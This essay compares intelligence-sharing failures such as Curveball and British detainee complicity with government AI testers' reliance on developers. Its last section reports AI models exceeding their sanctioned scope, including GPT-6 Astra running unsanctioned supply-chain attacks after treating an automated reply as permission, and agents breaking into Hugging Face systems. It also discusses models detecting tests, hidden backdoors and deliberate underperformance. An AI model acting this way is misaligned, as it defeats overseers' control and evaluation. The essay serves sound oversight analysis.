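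The CIA was less careful. In June 2002 its analysts wrote that Iraq had "provided" the training, and left out al-Libi's admission that he did not know the result. They restored the admission in September, and in January 2003 they wrote only that Iraq had "agreed" to provide training. But on 11 February 2003 Tenet told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Iraq "has also provided training in poisons and gases to two al-Qa'ida associates". The committee later asked the CIA for the basis for this statement, and had received no answer when it published its report. If Tenet was relying on al-Libi, then he, not the partner service, presented an uncertain claim as fact.

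In January 2004 al-Libi told CIA officers that he had invented the whole story, at first to get better treatment from the Americans and later to satisfy foreign interrogators who beat him. He had put the names of real al-Qaeda members into one false account to help him remember it and to make it more convincing. An analyst who checked the names would have found them genuine, just as Curveball's critics at the CIA found that he had described real places.

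The CIA reissued al-Libi's reports in February 2004 to show that he had withdrawn his claims. A prisoner may also lie when he retracts a statement, but nothing found in Iraq or learned from other detainees confirmed the training he had described.

### Blocked checks or neglected doubts

The BND's refusal to let Americans interview Curveball clearly made a difference. His failure to answer a question about a wall helped discredit him in 2004, and an American interviewer could have asked that question in 2001. However, the analysts who had explained away the wall might also have explained away a poor answer, for example by blaming drink or nerves.

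The man from the Iraqi National Congress is a useful comparison because the DIA questioned him itself, first in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and the DIA issued a formal notice in May. Access to him helped the Americans find out quickly that he was lying. But his claim about mobile laboratories still appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech, because the DIA had never withdrawn his original report. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the information came from him.

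So better access would probably have exposed Curveball sooner, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone acted on the result. The WMD Commission criticized the handling of both access and doubts. It thought intelligence leaders should have pressed harder for access "even at the cost of significant inter-liaison capital", meaning goodwill with the BND. But it put most of the blame on the agencies' strong assumptions about Iraq, which made one unvetted source seem sufficient.

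In both cases, there is little sign that officials held back criticism because they depended on the partner. The CIA repeatedly asked the BND for access to Curveball, and none of the officials involved is on record as holding back criticism to keep German reports coming. The pressure to stay quiet came from inside the American agencies, where people who doubted Curveball had to contradict analysts with more authority or managers who had already committed themselves. The same could happen at an AI testing body. Even if a company gave it everything it asked for, a tester's doubts could be dropped between the first draft and the version that senior officials approve.

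### Changes to sourcing and recalls

Before the war, the DIA sent a separate notice to announce that a source was a fabricator, but did not attach it to the source's earlier reports. An analyst who opened one of these reports had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same person, which was not always obvious from the text.

By March 2005 the DIA had begun to reissue such reports with the warning or recall notice attached electronically. The CIA's director was working on a system for all the agencies that would link each original report to any later correction. But the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each finished assessment relied on, so they could withdraw a false report without knowing which briefings had repeated it.

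The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations and told the president that policymakers should press analysts to explain how much they did not know, and should accept no important assessment without sharp questioning. These measures cannot make a partner produce its source, but they can help the recipient remember that it has never met him.

The Carnegie Endowment doubted the advice to push analysts harder. It argued that the inquiry had not settled whether the agencies needed more pressure or had already received too much from the White House. If the White House had pushed too hard, more questions from the same officials might make analysts even less willing to admit doubt.

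### Why failures cannot give an error rate

Both inquiries began with a disaster and worked backwards. This is a good way to learn how a false report was accepted, but it cannot show how often partners' unvetted reports are false.

Suppose an agency receives 900 reports from sources it cannot vet and 100 from sources it can, and that 5% of each group are false. Vetting makes no difference in this example, and unvetted sources account for 45 of the 50 false reports only because they supplied 90% of all reports. An inquiry that looked only at the false reports might wrongly conclude that vetting would have prevented most of them. To see whether vetting helps, the inquiry would also need to count the true reports from each group.

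Secrecy makes the imbalance worse. The Congressional Research Service notes that failures involving a foreign partner sometimes become public, while the benefits often remain hidden. An accurate tip, for example, may stay classified for decades. Even a correct report does not prove that anyone checked it properly because, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out, careless analysts can be right by chance.

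The WMD Commission also examined cases outside Iraq, including Libya and Afghanistan, and found some successes. But it chose these cases because they involved dangerous weapons, so they are not a representative sample of what partners supply. Even the Curveball record includes partners who were right. Foreign services spotted the wall, warned in April 2002 that Curveball behaved like a fabricator, and helped expose the man from the Iraqi National Congress.

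A fair test would take a random sample of partners' reports, chosen before anyone knew which were true, and compare their accuracy with that of reports from sources the agency had vetted itself. Neither inquiry attempted this, and only people with access to classified files could.

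## Case records: conditions on use and reluctance to press partners

The BND's secrecy stopped American officers from checking a source. A supplier can also restrict how a recipient uses material it has already received. In 2008 the British government relied on that right, on behalf of the United States, to keep evidence of a prisoner's mistreatment out of a published court judgment.

### The Binyam Mohamed case

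Pakistan arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian-born British resident, in 2002 and handed him to the United States. According to Inter Press Service, he spent seven years in American custody or under American control. He said interrogators had tortured him, including in Morocco. In 2008 he faced charges before a US military commission at Guantánamo Bay. His lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the British government to release documents that might show he had confessed under torture. The government had such documents because American officials had told MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about his interrogation in Pakistan.

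The High Court found in his favour on 21 August 2008, but left seven short paragraphs out of the published judgment because the foreign secretary, David Miliband, objected to them. Their full text is now in the Court of Appeal's *Redacted Paragraphs* (2010). American interrogators had deliberately kept Mohamed from sleeping and observed the effects. They had shackled him during interviews and played on his fear that he would leave US custody and "disappear". His guards were watching him in case he harmed himself. The judges concluded that anyone at MI5 who read the reports would have understood all this. They added that if Britain had treated him this way, it would have broken undertakings it gave in 1972, after its security forces used similar methods on prisoners in Northern Ireland.

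None of this identified an informant or an agent. Miliband objected under the control principle, which left the decision to publish with the United States because it had supplied the information. He did not have to show that these particular paragraphs would help an enemy.

### The American warning

US officials had told the British government in writing that disclosure could harm intelligence sharing between the two countries. In February 2009 the High Court judges kept the paragraphs secret for that reason. Reuters reported that the judges accused the United States of threatening to end intelligence cooperation, and that Miliband's lawyers had told them the threat still stood under President Obama. The judges considered themselves powerless to publish the paragraphs, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Evidence of Guantánamo torture ‘buried’* (2009).

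Miliband told Parliament the next day that the Americans had never threatened to break off cooperation and had only warned of harm to existing arrangements. The Observer then reported that the Foreign Office had itself asked the US State Department for a letter setting out the US position. If so, the warning is weaker evidence of what the Americans would have done unprompted. The British government also had its own reason to want the paragraphs kept secret, because they showed how much MI5 had known.

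The judges had to estimate how likely the United States was to retaliate, and almost all their information about that came from the party that wanted secrecy. In October 2009 they reconsidered the evidence, decided that the risk to national security was not serious, and ordered publication. Miliband appealed, and at the hearing his side suggested that the High Court's decision had been "irresponsible".

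### Why the Court of Appeal ordered disclosure

The Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010) records that all three appeal judges upheld the order to publish. They accepted that courts should give the control principle great weight, but they did not treat it as absolute. A court still has to balance the harm that disclosure might do against the public interest in open justice, which is stronger when the material concerns wrongdoing by the state.

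A recent American judgment made the balance easier to strike. In late 2009 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, had ruled on another Guantánamo prisoner's case and published findings that accepted Mohamed's account of his torture. The seven paragraphs could therefore add little to what an American court had already made public.

Miliband lost the case. In a statement printed in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), he accepted publication "in the light of disclosures in the US court" but claimed that the judgment upheld the control principle. He told MPs that he would have won if Kessler had not published her findings. If he was right, the recipient country's courts released evidence against its partner only after the partner's own courts had done so.

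One of the judgments also changed between draft and publication. Lord Neuberger, one of the three appeal judges, had written a passage highly critical of MI5. The government's barrister saw the draft, as parties normally do, and wrote to object, and Neuberger toned the passage down. The other parties complained that they had not had a proper chance to respond, and on 26 February the court issued a further version that restored much of the criticism. The episode shows that a well-argued objection to a draft can lead someone to soften criticism even without a fear of losing access, since Neuberger did not need MI5's cooperation to do his job. Outsiders learned of the change only because the other parties knew about the letter.

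### What happened after publication

The White House said it was disappointed and would bear the ruling in mind in future decisions, but the United States did not publicly suspend cooperation. According to *British Government Loses Court Battle Over Former Guantanamo Detainee* (2010), Miliband said intelligence sharing had not suffered and again pointed to the earlier American disclosure. That disclosure makes the case a poor test of the original warning, because the Americans might have reacted more strongly if a British court had been the first to reveal the information.

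They might also have shared less without announcing it. Kenneth Clarke, then the justice secretary, said in 2012 that he was sure the Americans had begun to cut back. He offered no figures, and he was promoting a bill that depended on the claim.

That bill became the Justice and Security Act 2013. Mohamed had relied on the English courts' power to order someone who has become mixed up in another's wrongdoing to disclose information about it. The Act stops courts from using this power to obtain information that comes from the intelligence services or relates to them. It also allows closed hearings in civil cases, where the government can show secret evidence to the judge but not to the person suing. A security-cleared lawyer represents that person's interests but generally cannot discuss the evidence with them after seeing it.

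Mohamed's 2008 claim would therefore probably fail today. The United States did not have to carry out any threat before Parliament changed the law to reassure it and other partners. Ministers also wanted to be able to use secret evidence in court. They had paid settlements to Mohamed and other former detainees in 2010, and they argued that the government could not defend itself in such cases without it.

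### British officers and American prisoners

The same Act gave more powers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the nine MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. The committee used them to investigate how British officers had behaved when allies mistreated prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its report, *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), is the most detailed public record of whether a service receiving intelligence held back criticism of the partner supplying it.

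British officers took part in an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 interviews of detainees, most of whom the United States was holding. They also sent questions for others to ask. The Committee looked at 863 named cases in the agencies' documents and made two counts that bear on reluctance:

- In 232 cases, British staff went on supplying questions or intelligence to a partner after they knew or suspected that it was mistreating the detainee, or after they should have suspected it.
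- In 198 cases, they received intelligence from a detainee whom they knew someone had mistreated, or whose treatment was unknown but should have made them suspicious.

The first count is about 27% of the named cases and the second about 23%. A case can appear in both, so the two can't be added together. Both also include cases in which staff suspected nothing but, in the Committee's opinion, should have. Other cases may be missing, because the Committee counted only named detainees and formal records were lacking for at least part of the period. The number of times British staff knowingly carried on could be higher or lower than either count. The counts also don't measure how often anyone complained, since an officer might protest about a prisoner's treatment and still send questions for him.

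In some of the cases behind the counts, British intelligence could hardly have been unaware of how prisoners were being treated. In March 2003 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence service, learned that interrogators were depriving Khalid Sheikh Mohammed of sleep. He was the most important al-Qaeda prisoner in American custody. SIS and MI5 did not know where he was, but both sent questions for interrogators to ask him, and SIS asked for no assurances about his treatment. In another case, SIS went on accepting reports from a prisoner's questioning after an intelligence officer told it that the prisoner had been on "sleep deprivation and red-light for almost two months".

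British staff often learned of mistreatment from the partner itself. The Committee found 128 incidents in which foreign services told British officers about what appeared to be mistreatment, compared with 25 in which the detainee told them and 13 in which officers apparently witnessed it. Unlike the Americans who relied on Curveball, the British had information about what their partner was doing.

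### Fear of losing access, or something else

The British agencies had a lot to lose by complaining to the United States. SIS received about 16,500 American reports between July 2003 and the end of May 2004, and about one in six came from detainees. It had few sources of its own on al-Qaeda and expected an attack on Britain. The Committee wrote that the United States could have responded to a complaint by barring British officers from seeing detainees and no longer passing on what the detainees said.

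The Committee found that in some documents an officer plainly did not want to raise a prisoner's treatment for fear of damaging relations with the United States. One SIS officer watched a prisoner being taken to an aircraft in a sealed box six feet long, and was "tempted to speak out" but did not. When SIS did protest about the same man, it wrote that his treatment "might have fallen below the standard that we all agree to be appropriate". One would expect such a soft complaint from a service that wanted to keep the relationship going.

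A former SIS officer who had served in Baghdad told the Committee of a feeling that "we would lose our standing with the Americans" by not siding with them. He thought this mattered most to senior staff, whose careers did not benefit from raising concerns. MI5 noted in a late 2002 review that the Americans had moved important prisoners to places "where the chances of complaint from allied representatives are slight". MI5 did not claim that this was the reason for the moves, but an officer who read the review could have concluded that a partner known to complain would see fewer prisoners.

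SIS denied that it had been reluctant in principle to raise concerns. It argued that in some cases a complaint would not have helped the prisoner and might have put a vital source of intelligence at risk. The Committee replied that this sounded "very much like a balancing act". The tester in the model of a decision to publish makes a similar calculation, weighing a small benefit against a possible loss of access. SIS's defence therefore confirms that access was part of its reasoning, though an officer who was sure that a complaint would achieve nothing might have stayed silent even with no access to lose.

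The agencies gave several other explanations. SIS said that it had assumed the United States would act lawfully, as it always had in SIS's experience, and that nobody at headquarters was responsible for putting separate reports together. Officers in the field had little guidance on what counted as mistreatment. The agencies described the reports they received as "isolated incidents", but the Committee found 38 from 2002 alone and did not accept that so many could be isolated.

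Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for later years. In January 2006, when MI5 was already discussing allegations of torture and secret prisons, it reviewed its cooperation with the United States. It assessed the legal and reputational risks as low and concluded that the benefits of cooperation "clearly outweigh the negatives". MI5's director general later told the Committee that the agency had not yet known the full facts, and that it would have needed the relationship even if it had. Both may be true, but the review considered only whether to keep cooperating, and a service can complain to a partner without ending cooperation.

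The Committee found no "smoking gun" in the documents showing that the agencies had a policy of overlooking mistreatment, but it described Britain as a junior partner "distinctly uncomfortable at the prospect of complaining to its host". On this evidence, some officers certainly withheld or softened criticism to protect access. It is impossible to say how many of the 232 cases this explains, because officers rarely record why they did not complain.

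Some discussions may have left no record. Craig Murray, a former British ambassador to Uzbekistan who objected to the use of intelligence obtained through torture there, told the Committee that the Foreign Office had held regular meetings on the subject without keeping minutes. The Foreign Office had told an earlier inquiry that the meetings were informal. The Committee never saw any minutes, and agreed with Murray that the matter might have stayed secret if he had not spoken up.

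### An overseer without its witnesses

The Committee needed the government's cooperation as much as British officers needed American cooperation. It asked to question 23 people from SIS and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5. The prime minister, Theresa May, ruled out anyone who had been junior at the time or who had been involved in legal proceedings, which left four. Those four could not discuss particular operations, and the Committee could not quote them.

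The Committee refused these terms, ended its inquiry and published what it had. It described the restrictions in detail and warned that its conclusions were provisional. Losing the four witnesses mattered, because officers who had been there could have explained what they feared. But the Committee remained free to criticise, and readers knew which evidence was missing and who had withheld it. It was in a stronger position than a service with a foreign partner, because it had its own legal status and already held some 40,000 documents.

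In the House of Commons on 2 July 2018, a minister accepted part of the criticism, conceding that the agencies took "too long to understand fully, and take appropriate action on" the risks of working with foreign partners (Parallel Parliament, 2018). He also pointed to guidance the government published in 2010 for officers who deal with prisoners in foreign custody. It tells them to consider the risk of mistreatment before they send questions, to seek assurances where necessary and to refer serious cases upwards. This helps with officers' reluctance to press partners, because an officer who asks for an assurance is following a rule the partner knows about and need not appear to be making a personal accusation.

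### Iran before the revolution

The CIA in Iran is the usual example of an intelligence service that learned too little because it did not want to offend its host. The Shah disliked foreign officials meeting his opponents, and the United States depended on him for its listening sites near the Soviet border. On this account, the CIA limited its contact with the opposition to keep his goodwill, relied on his security service, and failed to notice how weak he had become.

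*Iran: Evaluation of U.S. Intelligence Performance Prior to November 1978*, a staff report for a subcommittee of the House intelligence committee published in January 1979, found that the CIA had produced no reports from sources inside the religious opposition in the two years to November 1977. It concluded that long-standing American attitudes to the Shah had discouraged the collection of intelligence on his opponents and left policymakers with little appetite for analysis of his position. The report blamed policymakers as well as the intelligence agencies for the failure. American policy was based on the assumption that the Shah would survive, so few people in Washington considered whether he might fall.

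These findings are consistent with a fear of offending the Shah, but they fit equally well with confidence that he was secure. An official with that confidence would have seen little point in cultivating clerics, even if the Shah had not minded. The CIA needed sources that did not depend on the Shah's permission if the problem was fear, or someone to challenge its assumptions if the problem was overconfidence.

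Robert Jervis, a political scientist whom the CIA asked to review its analysts' work on Iran, favoured the second kind of explanation. He published his findings, with later reflections, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). The CIA had only a few analysts on Iran, and they underestimated the influence of religion. They also believed that the Shah would use force if he was ever in real danger, so they took his restraint as a sign that the protests were manageable. Only the Shah's fall could prove this belief wrong, and by then it would be too late. Jervis did not think that policymakers had pressed the analysts to reach a comforting conclusion.

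Better contacts would have shown the CIA how many Iranians opposed the Shah and how well the clerics could organise them. But an analyst who believed the Shah would crush any serious revolt could have accepted all this and still expected him to survive. The restrictions on contact probably made the failure worse without being its main cause.

Deference also did not preserve the listening sites, which the United States lost when the Shah fell in 1979. A recipient that protects its access should allow for the chance of losing it anyway. In the earlier model, the value of future access falls from 90 to about 26 if access has a one-in-five chance of ending in each round for some unrelated reason.

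### How often partners cut access

Threats to cut off a partner service, and fears of being cut off, are much easier to find than public cases of it happening. In 2018, Pakistan decided to end counterterrorism cooperation after a dispute over aid. The table lists six other public cases.

| Date | Who restricted intelligence to whom | Reported reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The United States to New Zealand | New Zealand's refusal to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons | Until 2009, but only in part |
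| 2015 | Germany's BND to the US National Security Agency | The Americans would not justify their search terms | About eight months |
| 2017 | British police to the United States | American leaks about the Manchester Arena bombing | About a day |
| March 2025 | The United States to Ukraine | Pressure on Ukraine to negotiate with Russia | About a week |
| 2025 | Dutch services to the United States | Concern about politicisation and human rights | No end date announced |
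| Late 2025 | The United Kingdom to the United States | American attacks on suspected drug boats | No end date announced |

In February 1985, David Lange's government in New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States ended joint exercises and restricted intelligence sharing. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, intelligence ties were fully restored only in August 2009, more than 24 years later. The dispute was over a policy that could have affected American warships everywhere if other allies had copied it. New Zealand's intelligence officers had not criticised the United States, and could not have kept their access by being more tactful.

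The suspension of intelligence to Ukraine came closest to a punishment for speaking out. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and Vice President Vance accused President Zelensky of ingratitude during an argument in front of reporters at the White House. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed on 5 March that the United States had paused intelligence sharing. The argument probably affected the timing, but Ratcliffe linked the pause to doubts about whether Zelensky was committed to peace. Sharing resumed on 11 March because Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Even a week without warnings of missile attacks is dangerous for a country at war, so the United States did not need to keep up the pressure for long.

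In the other four cases, the United States was the country receiving intelligence. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they now sometimes withheld information from the Americans. They decided case by case and did not announce a general suspension. They said they watched for political misuse of their intelligence and for human rights violations, and that working relations with the American agencies were still good.

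CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The United States had begun destroying such boats, killing the people aboard. British officials reportedly thought the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false, and the British government would not discuss intelligence matters. If CNN was right, Britain applied the lesson of the detainee cases and withheld help from a partner it depends on because it believed the help would contribute to unlawful killing.

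The six restrictions followed disputes over policy, leaks, or what the recipient might do with the intelligence. None was a response to a service's critical assessment of its partner. This suggests that services are less likely to lose access because of criticism alone than many officials fear. The evidence is weak, however, because a list of public cases leaves out services that avoided giving offence and partners that quietly sent fewer reports.

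### Disputes that did not end cooperation

The German case shows that a service can make demands of a much larger partner. The BND ran a listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where it searched communications for terms that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. German politicians learned in 2015 that some of the terms concerned European targets. The BND then asked the NSA to justify each term for internet searches, and stopped passing on the results when the NSA did not. German media reported that cooperation resumed in early 2016, after the NSA began supplying justifications. The BND had leverage because the Americans wanted what the station collected.

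After the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, American newspapers published details of the investigation, including photographs of bomb fragments, that British officials thought had come from the US government. British police stopped sharing information about the attack with the US, then resumed about a day later after receiving assurances. Because they withheld only that information, the wider exchange of intelligence could continue during the dispute.

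Even the detainee records include cases in which British agencies refused their partners. The Intelligence and Security Committee found that SIS and MI5 sometimes stopped supplying intelligence when they learned that a detainee was being mistreated. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the Committee that it sometimes refused CIA requests to use its material and that, as far as it knew, the CIA had always respected those refusals. In those cases the control principle restrained the more powerful partner, because Britain had supplied the intelligence.

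The exchange between GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA, is also very hard to replace. Each relies on stations and skills that the other has built over decades. A serious complaint can put some of the cooperation at risk but not all of it, because the side that ends the relationship loses intelligence too. Officers at a remote American base in Afghanistan may still have felt they had nothing to bargain with. They depended on their hosts for access to the next prisoner, even if their government was in a stronger position.

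Mutual need also limited the rift with New Zealand. Nicky Hager, a New Zealand journalist, interviewed staff of the country's signals intelligence agency for *Secret Power* (1996) and concluded that most of its cooperation with the Americans had continued after 1985, although the public had the impression that it had ended. The agency kept working with its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai. New Zealand could listen to parts of the South Pacific that its allies did not cover as well. Its government never withdrew the nuclear ban that had caused the rift.

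## What AI testers can check, and how their position differs from an intelligence service's

The BND refused to let American officers question Curveball before the Iraq war. Government testers are better placed, because once they have access to a model they can question it directly. They can ask the same question a thousand times, or change one word and compare the answers. But they still depend on the developer for much of what they need to interpret the results, including how it trained the model and whether customers will get the same version.

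### What running the model establishes

When testers see a model complete a task, they know it can do it, whatever its developer claims. In December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network built without a planted way in. It tested three OpenAI models, and to succeed, the models had to obtain password data belonging to the research network's chief administrator account. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

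A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success, since better instructions or tools might have helped it succeed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in 2025, said that its methods fell far short of drawing out everything a determined user could get from a model, and that the science was too young for testers to certify a system as safe. AISI was still cautious in December 2026, when it called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

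AISI also listed weaknesses in the test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. No human or AI team responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. The test is therefore good evidence of the models' skill, but weaker evidence of what they could do to a well-defended company. OpenAI caused none of these weaknesses, and AISI can fix most of them without OpenAI's help.

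A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of a September 2026 study of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of an exercise, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI used other AI models to simulate everything GPT-6 Astra encountered, so that no attack could do real harm. The simulation also gave GPT-6 Astra a chance to detect the test. Similarly, a human source who knows that an intelligence service is vetting him can behave better than he normally would.

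### What testers have to take on trust

Testers usually cannot confirm that the version they examined is the one the developer releases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during 20 working days of testing. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had cautioned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results did not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. AISI can repeat its tests on the public version, but if that version refuses the tasks, AISI will not learn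 whether the underlying model has changed.

Testers also need to know how a model was trained in order to interpret its answers. A model may fail a question about pathogens because the developer kept the relevant research out of its training data, or because it is withholding an answer it could give. A high score can also mislead if the training data included the test questions. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no leading company had given outside evaluators more than basic information about training data, such as which topics the company had left out.

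Safeguards are easier to examine because testers can attack them, but testers need to know which ones are on, and this can vary between users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so a tester with an ordinary account would not encounter those limits. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester could check this if it had OpenAI's requests. With only its own requests, it might get a lower figure and not know whether OpenAI had exaggerated or had used requests that were easier to refuse.

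Usage logs record what people asked a model to do and how it responded. Testers cannot recreate these logs by running the model, because the logs cover events outside the test. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical investigator who can see only a model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour is an outside regulator called in after an incident. The regulator needs the company's cooperation to see anything more.

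A company may also share only the conclusion of its internal tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR was in much the same position as an intelligence service that receives finished intelligence without the raw data behind it.

### What each level of access supports

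Evaluators often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model they can see, but they do not all use the terms the same way. Charnock and colleagues count testing a version without safeguards as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put it in a separate "outside-the-box" category. In *AI Forensics*, grey-box access means seeing a company's logs and settings but not the inside of the model. A minister who hears that a tester had grey-box access should therefore ask what the tester saw.

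Testers who can only send queries can find obvious weaknesses and check whether the safeguards stop a dangerous request. They cannot search thoroughly for rare faults, because a model accepts too many possible inputs. If one prompt in 10,000 triggered a hidden behaviour, 1,000 random prompts would miss it about nine times in ten. Queries are therefore an unreliable way to find backdoors, the hidden triggers that someone may have built into a model.

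If a version with reduced safeguards completes a dangerous task and the public version refuses, testers know that the safeguards caused the refusal. They also learn more about the harm the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. AISI had the cyber safeguards turned off for both of its Astra studies. But testers may have to trust the developer's account of what it removed, since the model could still have learned some caution during training.

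Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Testers who can read this reasoning may be able to tell whether a model could not solve a problem or chose not to. In the September study, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers could not have learned from its actions alone that it had noticed this. Visible reasoning may become less useful, however. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

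Testers can measure a model's behavior more precisely if they have access to its internals. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. Testers who ask 1,000 times should expect about 10 such answers, but could easily get 5 or 15. If they can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can calculate the chance of a short answer directly. They may also be able to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or look for internal signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues expect full access to give the most accurate results. Their evidence comes mainly from open models, because as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet tried full access on a closed one.

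AISI and CAISI have sometimes had much more access than the ability to query a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes details of how their safeguards work, including known vulnerabilities and the scores that their filters assign to requests. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this access helped its evaluations. The access was useful for finding ways past the safeguards, but it would not have shown the institutes whether the companies' staff responded properly when a filter flagged a request.

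To answer questions like that, testers need documents, internal systems and staff they can interview. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to give testers this kind of access. In March 2026 a METR employee began a three-week test of part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even on site, they could see only what OpenAI allowed, and they could not query the model involved or look directly at relevant infrastructure data.

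Private evaluators may soon see more than government testers do. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would give METR and three other private evaluators access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers when an assessment required it, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How long the tests take

Deeper access doesn't help testers much if they have no time to use it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

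AISI had earlier estimated that automated tests should take a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. These tests give low confidence that testers have found the most a model can do. Adding manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments, which may include trials with human volunteers, could take several. On this timetable, testers with less than a week could do little more than run automated tests.

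Better tools may have sped up some of this work, but the tasks have also become longer. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so five days would be enough time for only two such runs in a row. Testers can run several copies at once if the developer allows it and they can pay for the computing power.

### Developers' reasons to limit access

A developer with no faults to hide may still restrict access to protect its model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the security risks of giving third parties access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Their access–risk matrix rates how much each type of access would contribute to each security risk. A high rating means that the access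 would be a primary way to cause the harm, and that the harm would be much harder to cause without it. The table shows ratings for five of the matrix's eight types of access.

| Type of access | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Getting round safeguards | Copying the model, harmful use, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental leaks | Working out how to build a similar model, getting round safeguards, harmful use, stolen credentials |
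| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Theft of the model, accidental leaks, stolen credentials |
| Training data | Working out how to build a similar model, accidental leaks | Tampering, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Test data and results | Accidental leaks | Working out how to build a similar model, getting round safeguards, stolen credentials |

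The matrix covers the risk to the developer, which has to be weighed against what a tester would learn. Developers have a weak case for withholding their internal test results, because these have only one high risk rating, for accidental leaks, and would let a tester check claims such as OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate.

Access that lets testers change a model's internals has four high ratings, but it is harder to judge. It includes both fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, and direct changes to safety controls. Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper, consider fine-tuning unlikely to pose significant security risks, partly because evaluators can do it through the developer's servers without ever holding a copy of the model. The high ratings may therefore apply more to direct changes than to fine-tuning.

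Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and Google, which builds frontier models, supported the project. Their study covered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government tester with security-cleared staff may be less likely to leak a model, but hostile states may try harder to break into its systems.

### A supplier that is also the subject

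The BND was reporting on Iraq's weapons, whereas an AI developer supplies the model and is also the subject of the assessment, so a bad result could delay its product or reduce its sales. Intelligence partners have sometimes reported on matters that involved them directly. SAVAK informed the CIA about opposition to the Shah, whom it served, and American officials told British officers about their own treatment of prisoners. But a liaison partner usually reports on someone else, so a developer has a stronger reason than most partner services to influence what the recipient sees.

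False claims about a model are also easier to expose after its release, because independent researchers can test it. By contrast, much of the evidence against Curveball became available only after American forces had reached Iraq. Independent researchers cannot, however, check a company's logs or the models it uses only internally.

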